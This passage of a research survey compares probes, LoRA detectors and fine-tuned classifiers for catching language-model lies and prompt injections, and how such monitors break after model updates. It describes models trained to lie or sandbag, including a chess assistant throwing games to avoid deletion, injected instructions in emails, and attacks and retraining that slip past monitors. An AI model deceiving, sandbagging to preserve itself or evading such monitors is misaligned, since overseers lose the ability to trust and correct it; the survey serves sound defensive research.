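| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

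The instruction-trained probe scored below 0.5 when both answers had the same prompt, meaning it ranked the true answer as more deceptive slightly more than half the time. On the formatting test, it ranked the correct answer as more deceptive 83% of the time. The fourth probe did well on the characters but did even worse than the instruction-trained probe on formatting.

The last probe's training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. A false answer to these questions follows the instruction, so the probe can't use obedience as a sign of truth. Its perfect score on the formatting test is expected, because the researchers chose its training data to remove this confusion, so its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence. All five probes read the same unchanged model, so they differ mainly because of their training examples, and partly because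 of which layers and tokens they read.

A probe trained on better data may still rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers had the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts they haven't identified.

### From one kind of deception to another

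The same weakness can make a probe look better than it is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on identical replies that followed honest or deceptive prompts. Three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, and four scored above 0.95 on a new dataset in which only the prompts differed. But on the role-playing data, where the deception is in the reply, the best probe scored 0.706. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the same data, possibly because the model is larger.

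An informal test of smaller models found even worse transfer. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it trained separate probes on three datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset but only 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing usually scored honest replies in the sandbagging dataset as more deceptive than the deceptive ones, with AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273. The role-playing replies were free text and the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format instead of deception. Llama-3.3-70B had also written all the replies, so the small models were reading another model's deception.

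A change of style can break a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on the Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, under eight changes of style. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but it fell sharply on restyled text. Adding restyled examples to the training data raised the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles that the probes had not seen. As with the long prompts to Gemini, different training data fixed the problem without changing the model. However, this remedy addresses style, and the paper found that the probes' failure to transfer between subjects had a different basis, in the geometry of the activations.

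Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried to improve transfer by changing the instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

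| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen on test data | 0.797 |

The last row overstates how well a probe would do in deployment, because choosing the best of many probes on the test data also selects for luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and a dataset contains 100 lies and 100 honest replies. If the probes' errors were independent, the best would score about 0.76 or 0.77 by chance. Real probes tested on the same examples make many of the same errors, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could account for part of the gain from 0.689 to 0.797. The researchers do report that specialized probes often beat the original on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance.

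Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activations therefore separate lies from honest replies in each dataset, though perhaps partly through shortcuts. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) recovered some of the lost performance on Llama-3.1-8B by restricting the probe to a few principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. With the right components, the probe did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

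Knowing which components to keep is difficult. Yoo and Skapars had a language model inspect the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the component represented a general form of deception. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap to an ideal selection on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

*Rift* (2026) found much better transfer. Its probes had a mean AUROC of 0.873 when tested on a different deception format within the same model family. They took as input each activation's similarity to activations from 48 neutral prompts, rather than the activation itself, which may have removed some details specific to the format. The result fits Yoo and Skapars's finding that a probe can transfer better when it has access to less of the activation.

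### Lies that come from training

A deployed model might lie because of something it learned in training, without a prompt telling it to. Researchers can imitate this by training a model to lie, but the model might come to believe the false statement or repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier models trained this way believed something other than what they said. They therefore trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

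They trained new probes for each of these models. For the instruction-trained probe, median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones, where guessing gives 0.50. For the "did you lie?" probe, the medians were 0.81 and 0.65.

Part of this failure came from the threshold. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so a lie usually scored higher than an honest reply. But the researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary chat, and the instruction-trained probe's threshold barely separated the two groups. An operator might recover some accuracy by resetting the threshold, but that would require verified lies from the model being monitored.

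Training the model to lie doesn't fully explain the instruction-trained probe's decline. Its balanced accuracy was also about 0.50 when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on that prompted model, so the training probably did cause that probe's decline.

Probes might be more useful on larger models, at least for detecting prompted lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, both probes did better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this trend extends to trained lies.

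### LoRA detectors trained on models' own lies

Probes that learn from instructions are trained without any actual lies, which might explain why they transfer poorly. Hopkins and colleagues instead trained detectors on lies that models themselves had told. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess assistant learns that it will be deleted if its rating gets too high, and then picks the worse of two moves. In another, the model learns from a series of examples that a star marks the correct answer. It then chooses a starred wrong answer and invents a reason that doesn't mention the star. Other settings involve contradicting known facts, agreeing with a mistaken user and speaking for a company with something to hide.

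The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with LoRA at rank 16. Each example was a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model had to answer with a single token, A or B. Half of the examples were lies. Training used about 5,000 examples at a time and lasted up to five passes. For the main test, they trained on half the lie types and tested on the rest.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types in the training data. On other types, it reached 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more settings did not improve transfer.

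The detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on one kind of sycophancy helped detect other kinds, and training on false claims of inability in an ASCII task helped detect lies by the chess assistant. Detectors trained on other types of lies could hardly detect sandbagging.

Shortcuts in the transcripts probably contributed. In the chess example that Hopkins and colleagues publish, the honest conversation describes a strong chess player, while the lying one contains a threat of deletion. A detector could tell the two apart from the system prompt alone, without using the move. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same problem with probes, so changing the model's weights doesn't remove it.

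Feature distortion is a less likely cause, because the detector had no random head. Martin and Roger's LoRA monitors for harm, which also answered with one token, transferred better to a new task, possibly because a reader can usually see harm in the text, while a lie depends on a belief that may not appear there.

### Three possible explanations

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, each of which fits some of the settings.

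The model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In the star example, the process that made it choose the starred option may not be available when it writes its explanation. If so, training could not teach it to report the cause. The researchers point out that models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had lied. But in the simplest versions of these prompts, the question about "the AI" also let the model write out its reasoning, while the question about itself required a single letter. Lack of access also can't explain factual lies, since the model had already given the correct answer in a neutral setting.

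Some of the labeled lies may not be attempts to mislead, because a model with little confidence in its answer may switch when a user disagrees. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in one sycophancy setting, where the model judges claims presented as its own. However, sycophancy detectors transferred fairly well to other kinds of sycophancy. Transfer was worst for sandbagging, where GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on nine of ten examples, so unclear labels don't explain the largest failure.

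The third possibility is that the prompt changes the model's beliefs. A model playing a company spokesperson may, in some sense, believe the company's story, and a detector trained on such cases would learn to spot a change of role. But the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.976 under the characters' prompts, so Llama-3.3-70B must still represent what it would say as an ordinary assistant. A detector based on the assistant's beliefs could use that information, even if it doesn't show what the character believes.

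None of these explanations is specific to LoRA. A probe would have the same trouble with unclear labels, changes of role, and a cause that the model doesn't represent. Hopkins and colleagues also note that they did not try full fine-tuning, that longer training might change the result, and that their settings do not include strategic deception in actual use.

### Asking a model whether it lied

A prompted monitor may do better than either kind of trained detector. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, with no training for the task, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Prompted Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the prompt and the type of lie.

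This doesn't show that training is harmful, because Qwen3-235B has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model. The two models may also have judged different transcripts, since the post describes Qwen3-235B as identifying its own deceptions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B would have given a better comparison, but the researchers' experiments with larger models were inconclusive, partly because the prompted scores left little room for improvement.

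The labels may also favor prompted monitors, because GPT-5 assigned them by reading transcripts with a written definition of lying, much as a large prompted monitor does. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own study. Their prompted judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, far better than the probes, but it could read the models' written reasoning, and the study kept only lies for which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

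A prompted monitor may also be checking facts instead of detecting lies. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. Every question received the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. Three prompted judges still distinguished the false denials from the true ones, with AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether one judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges seem to have relied on whether they could answer a question themselves, which usually matched whether Gemma could.

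An operator could still find this useful, because models share much of their general knowledge. But it won't help with a model's private goals or with facts that only the monitored model knows, which are the cases where activations are most useful.

### The nearest thing to a three-way test

In July 2026, nineteen teams entered lie detectors in Aletheia's Quest, a contest run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. The detectors had to work on Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models, including versions trained with LoRA to lie in different styles. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the monitored model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a judge. In the other, they could also use activations and token probabilities.

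The table averages EleutherAI's published AUROC scores over the three model families for the two validation datasets, called Iris and Notus.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (organizers' baseline) | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Probe that averages tokens (baseline) | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| "Did you lie?" probe (baseline) | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.966 | 0.885 |
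| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The simple judge nearly solved Iris but did little better than guessing on Notus. EleutherAI improved the judge by having it answer the question itself, then break the reply into separate claims, and then decide whether the reply was deceptive. When the team had access to the monitored model's internals, it added that model's probabilities of calling its own reply honest or dishonest. It used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no claims that the judge could check. The team later tested five linear probes on a wider set of data, and each ranked lies below honest replies on at least one dataset.

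On the last day, another team, SAIN Groningen, took the lead with a detector that included a LoRA fine-tune. Its mean AUROC was about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them, compared with EleutherAI's 0.926 and 0.945. This is the best result for LoRA on lies so far, and it suggests the poor transfer Hopkins and colleagues found can be avoided. But the method also used extensive prompting, and EleutherAI's account doesn't separate the effect of prompting from that of fine-tuning. Teams could also submit repeatedly to the same validation leaderboard, and the organizers planned to decide the final ranking on hidden test data.

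### What the lie studies can support

The probe and LoRA detectors scored surprisingly similarly on unfamiliar lies. Natarajan and colleagues' best single probe averaged 0.721, and Hopkins and colleagues' LoRA detectors scored 0.70 to 0.75. The probe learned from about 200 simple facts paired with opposite instructions, while the LoRA detectors learned from thousands of examples that included actual lies. Both tests use some material from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. But the models, most of the datasets and the rules for labeling lies differ, so the similar scores don't show that the methods are equally good.

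The evidence shows that training a detector on one set of lies is not enough to make it general, whether or not the training changes the model's weights. It gives no reason to prefer LoRA over a probe for detecting lies. The LoRA probes for fabricated facts beat linear probes on the same data, but nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to deliberate lies.

A fair test would train a linear probe, an attention probe, a LoRA detector and a fully fine-tuned detector on the same lies from the same model, then test them all on lie types left out of training. All the detectors should see the same question about whether the model lied, because different wording could help some of them and not others. The test should also tune the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning separately and repeat each run with several seeds. For comparison, it should include the same model with only a prompt,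 plus a larger prompted model to measure the effect of size.

The examples matter as much as the methods. Honest and lying replies should appear under the same prompts, so that no detector can succeed by recognizing that a prompt applies pressure or assigns a role. Researchers should establish what the model believes without relying on the kind of judge they are testing, and they should report how many lies each detector catches when it flags at most 1% of ordinary conversations. Hopkins and colleagues have released their datasets, so other researchers could start by training probes on the same examples and splits, after correcting for the differences between honest and lying prompts.

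## Prompt injection: probes against fine-tuned detectors

"Forward last week's invoices to this address" is an ordinary request if the user types it, but a prompt injection if it appears in an email the user wants the assistant to summarize. A monitor for harmful requests can judge a sentence largely by its content, but an injection monitor also has to track where the sentence came from.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, consider outside text to be data, so an assistant that obeys even a harmless instruction in a retrieved document has malfunctioned. They compare this separation of data from instructions to a computer security rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, explain that an injection, unlike a jailbreak, subverts the application's task and may ask for nothing harmful.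 They treat direct conversations with a chatbot as free of injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves.

Instructions from outside sources aren't always attacks, however, because emails and web pages often contain instructions for human readers. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count text in a tool output as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested, so a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop doesn't count. *AlignSentinel* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate classes for instructions that fit the user's task, instructions that conflict with it, and text without instructions.

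### Comparing activations before and after a document

TaskTracker, the detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, records the model's activations once after the user's request alone and once after the request and the outside text. Both times, a short template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker takes the activation vector h of the last token before the model answers, and a linear probe reads the difference:

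Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

score = σ(w·Δ + b)

The subtraction removes much of what depends on the user's request. Suppose the vectors have two entries, w = (0, 4) and b = −4, and one user wants a summary while another wants a translation:

| Case | Before | After | Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, clean document | (4, 1) | (4.2, 1.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| Summary, document with an injection | (4, 1) | (4.5, 3) | (0.5, 2) | 0.98 |
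| Translation, clean document | (1, 3) | (1.1, 3.2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.04 |

If the probe applied the same w to the "after" vectors, it would rank the clean translation above the injected summary (3.2 versus 3).

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probe without attacks, using trivia questions and everyday tasks inserted into paragraphs from a question-answering dataset. They then tested it on inserted jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, and its AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.99 on each of six models. In a harder test on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, clean and injected documents contained the same questions, but only the injected ones addressed them to the model. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 at layer 23 and 0.577 at layer 7, so only the later layers clearly separated questions addressed to the model from questions that were part of the text.

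TaskTracker also did better than the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, a fine-tuned text classifier. With Phi-3 14B, TaskTracker's AUROC was 0.996 on the researchers' own test, against 0.974 for Prompt Guard. On a private dataset with longer documents, tool use and subtler injections, TaskTracker scored 0.934 and Prompt Guard 0.728. A proprietary classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959 there, and retraining the TaskTracker probe on that data raised its score to 0.989. But Phi-3 14B has about 50 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard, so size may explain TaskTracker's advantage over Prompt Guard.

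Other detectors use attention instead of activation vectors. *BASIS* (2026) gives each attention head a number ρ for how its attention divides between the instructions and the data, and trains a linear probe on these numbers:

score = σ(w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + b)

A head has a positive weight if its attention shifts toward the instructions when an injection is present, and a negative weight if its attention shifts toward the data.

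### Detectors that read only text

Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the classifier in that comparison, comes in two sizes. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes both as fine-tuned versions of small open encoders from Microsoft, with a training penalty that discourages overfitting to harmless examples. The larger version is called "86M", but it has about 279 million parameters when the table that turns words into vectors is included. It flags jailbreaks as well as injections.

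An operator can give a text classifier information about the source of its input by running it only on tool outputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that labelling the source can also help. Sheltron, a 68-million-parameter detector, accepts a marker for the type of input text. Marking tool outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-alarm rate from 28.6% to 10.6% on one set of harmless outputs and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another.

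Also giving Sheltron the user's request worked less well. AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of injections it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's developers don't document this use, so the request may have been an unfamiliar kind of input.

The clearest example of LoRA comes from Jacob and colleagues, who used it to train a Llama detector and trained several smaller models in full. Their best detector caught 65.3% of injections at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while the first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. They tested on datasets separate from the training ones, but they had selected both, and Prompt Guard was not trained on their selection. The gain over Prompt Guard could come from the data, the larger model or LoRA.

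### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Researchers often pool several datasets, then train on a random part and test on the rest. If each dataset has its own style, a classifier can score well by recognizing which dataset an example came from.

Suppose there are ten datasets of equal size, five containing only attacks and five containing only harmless text. A classifier knows nothing about attacks, but it identifies an example's dataset 89% of the time and answers with that dataset's label. When it picks the wrong dataset, four of the other nine still have the right label. Its accuracy on a random split is

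0.89 + 0.11 × 4/9 = 0.94

When one attack dataset is left out of training, the classifier has to match each example from that dataset to one of the nine remaining datasets. Only four of those contain attacks, so picking at random would give 44% accuracy.

The 89% is a measured figure. *When Benchmarks Lie* pooled 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text, and a linear classifier could name an example's dataset from Llama-3.1-8B's activations that often. The study then trained linear probes to detect attacks and compared AUROC under the two kinds of test:

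| Model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Datasets with a single label make the shortcut easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. Holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text.

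Results varied even more on InjecAgent, where the injections sit in tool responses. The held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. A probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B caught a smaller share than the one on Llama-3.1-8B, with 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the final layer.

The study tested seven ways to close the gap, and none changed held-out accuracy by more than two points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made accuracy slightly worse, apparently because those directions also help separate attacks from harmless text.

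Only the probes went through this test, so the study doesn't show whether retraining the model would narrow the gap or widen it.

### Fine-tuned detectors on unfamiliar benchmarks

Liu provides indirect evidence by testing fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. τ-bench contains customer-service records, into which Liu inserted InjecAgent's attacks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors and a prompted monitor caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

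| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA because of its training data. Liu found that the data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used in this test. Someone choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which misses almost every AgentDojo injection.

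Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was new. Its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench records, it caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks' attacks and its training data.

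*PromptSleuth* (2025) reports an even sharper drop for a detector fine-tuned for the study. The detector classified its original dataset perfectly but missed 85 of 100 attacks when their content changed and the task structure stayed the same. Random test examples from the original dataset would not have revealed this weakness.

### Fixed and retrained models on the same examples

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of a probe with full fine-tuning in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They trained three detectors on the same 31,998 examples and tested them on another 8,002. Each attack was in the middle of a harmless document so that length would not reveal it. One detector was the probe from *PIShield* (2025), a linear classifier on the last token's activations at one layer. The other two, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2, were fully fine-tuned for three epochs.

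| Detector | Weights trained | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless Wikipedia texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 4,097 | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard | 184 million | 94.5% | 4.9% | 39.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 279 million | 92.9% | 4.7% | 47.2% |

Both fine-tuned detectors learned to flag Wikipedia text even when it contained no attack. After one training pass, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia texts, but it caught only 25% to 33% of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia text. By the third pass, it caught 76% to 80% of the attacks but flagged almost half of the harmless texts. The probe caught all of the attacks. Selecting a version of Prompt Guard 2 by its overall score would have favored the third pass and hidden its false positives.

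Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning gives an encoder enough freedom to learn this shortcut, while a linear probe can't learn it. But the probe also used a model about 30 times larger, and a small encoder may need the shortcut because it can't separate the attacks well enough without it. Testing a probe on Prompt Guard 2's original encoder would help distinguish these explanations. Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion doesn't easily explain the result, because both encoders already had trained classification heads.

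This was also a random split, with Wikipedia texts in both the training and test data. The result shows that retraining can create a blind spot even on sources seen in training, but it doesn't show how either method handles a new source.

*When Benchmarks Lie* tests a probe on sources it was not trained on, and the result depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 20.5%. These figures, from the strictest setting, contradict the paper's claim that probes catch more of these attacks at matched false-positive rates. At 3%, the probe caught 60.4%, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard, a fine-tuned model of the same size that targets harmful content instead of injections.

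None of these studies trains a probe, a LoRA detector and a fully fine-tuned detector on the same model and injections. They show that a probe can match or beat smaller fine-tuned encoders and that either kind of detector can fail on an unfamiliar source, but they don't show where LoRA falls between probes and full fine-tuning. The closest controlled comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, by Alderete and colleagues, concerns harmful prompts. Their small classifiers' false-alarm rates on unfamiliar harmless prompts that look harmful had standard deviations of 8.8 to 19.6 points across random seeds. A single run of each method on injections could easily rank them wrongly.

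### Harmless text that contains instructions

Before Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained it, the released PIShield probe seemed to react to almost any instruction. It flagged 97.6% of the harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, but none of those from Wikipedia.

Some tests of false alarms use NotInject, a dataset of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). Kale and Vishwanath devised a more demanding test for agents. For each AgentDojo injection, they scored the same point in the same conversation without the injection. They also replaced the injected request with a harmless notice formatted like the attack, or with an ordinary instruction to a human reader.

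Standard training data contain only conversations with an attack, and the harmless examples are other moments in those conversations. A probe can therefore use the position in the conversation and the length of the text as clues. Seven such numbers, with no activations at all, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless examples that match the attacks in position or formatting. These are the median results over six open models at the default threshold, first for applications in the training data and then for new ones:

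| Result | Standard probe, familiar | Matched examples, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched examples, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Flags a harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Flags a harmless instruction to a reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Catches an attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

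The new training data removed most false alarms without changing the monitored model, but the probe also missed many more of the plainly worded attacks in new applications. The improved probe also used a different training procedure. A probe trained with that procedure on the old data still flagged 59% of the familiar conversations that contained no injection, so most of the improvement came from the new data.

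The kind of clean example mattered more than the number. With the classifier and layer fixed, adding clean conversations at the same moments as the attacks cut false alarms on those conversations from 57% to 22%, while adding as many clean examples from other moments cut them only to 45%. This may help explain an earlier result in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), where reducing the share of injected documents in the training data lowered false alarms but hurt detection more.

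The same data also improved a simple classifier based on word frequencies. When the threshold was set using normal traffic from the new applications, the classifier caught 87% of the attacks there that had fooled the agent, and the probe caught 74%. When the threshold came from the training applications, the classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. An operator who can collect normal traffic before launch may therefore not need to read the model's activations to detect attacks like those in AgentDojo.

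An agent reads several tool outputs per task, so false alarms add up. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2, another fine-tuned detector, flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors at that rate would interrupt about 71% of tasks, close to the measured 69.1%. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that merely confirmed a password change.

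False alarm rates are easier to predict from one benchmark to another than detection rates. Liu compared how the detectors ranked on AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for injections caught.

### Persistent attackers and deployed agents

The detection rates so far come from fixed collections of attacks, and Liu describes such rates as upper bounds. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* warns that the first Prompt Guard is not immune to adaptive attacks, and *When Benchmarks Lie* cites a 2025 study in which such attacks got past twelve defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Kale and Vishwanath did not test their probe against adaptive attacks. No matched result here shows whether probes or fine-tuned detectors withstand them better.

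Anthropic nevertheless uses probes to detect prompt injection. According to Kale and Vishwanath, its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes injection probes that check tool outputs in many of its products. As the blogger cozypet reads the card for the earlier Opus 4.8, that model alone was more vulnerable to injection than Opus 4.7, but the probes, which are on by default in most of Anthropic's agent products, brought the whole system back to about Opus 4.7's level.

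Success rates over repeated prompt injection attempts are more informative than the rate for a single attempt. VentureBeat reports both from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

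If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would pass 78.6% within ten attempts. It actually took up to 200, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The average success rate for single attempts therefore can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

Anthropic also tested the later Opus 5 for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the browser scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The figures also don't separate the model's own resistance from any help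 from monitors, so they can't rank kinds of monitor.

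## When the monitored model is itself retrained

Developers test a monitor on one version of a model, but the deployed model keeps changing. The company that makes it releases updates, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. Both change the model's activations without regard to the monitor. Some developers also use a monitor's score as a training reward, so the model learns to score low. This training favors any change that lowers the score, whether or not the model behaves better.

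### How each monitor depends on the old weights

A linear probe reads activations that retraining has moved, so its scores can change even though nobody has touched the probe.

A LoRA monitor depends on the old weights in every layer it adapts. Training chose the update BA to work with the original matrix W. If a new version changes W to W + ΔW, an operator who installs the old adapter in it computes with

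W + ΔW + BA

and nobody has trained or tested that combination. A customer's own LoRA update creates the same problem. The operator can avoid it by keeping the old model for the adapter and having it read the new model's text. This may work well for fabricated facts, since Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes lost little accuracy on other models' text, but it gives up the new model's activations.

A separate text classifier doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations, and Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that such classifiers are easier to reuse across models. The classifier can still fail if the retrained model writes differently, or if a customer teaches the model an encoding the classifier can't read.

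Nearly all the experiments test only probes. No study appears to have compared a probe, a LoRA monitor and a fully fine-tuned monitor after the same change to the monitored model.

### After an update, the ranking survives but the threshold may not

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts follow the same distribution shifted to mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update to the monitored model adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9% of harmless prompts and catches 95% of harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1, the threshold flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and catches 37% of harmful ones. AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases because the order of the scores doesn't change.

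Real updates can do this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on open models of up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to a later version. They made 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These are some of their results:

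| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to assistant | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

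In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than those two figures imply because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. An operator would soon notice so many false alarms. The last row is more dangerous because the probe lost half its detections, and the only outward sign would be fewer alarms.

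Turning a base model into an assistant seems to move the threshold most. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons between a base model and an assistant, but in only one of eight comparisons between two assistant-trained versions. The two groups of comparisons differed in their data and in how the models processed the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes for whether a model recognizes a test. The probe directions from three stages of the Olmo models' later training had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion.

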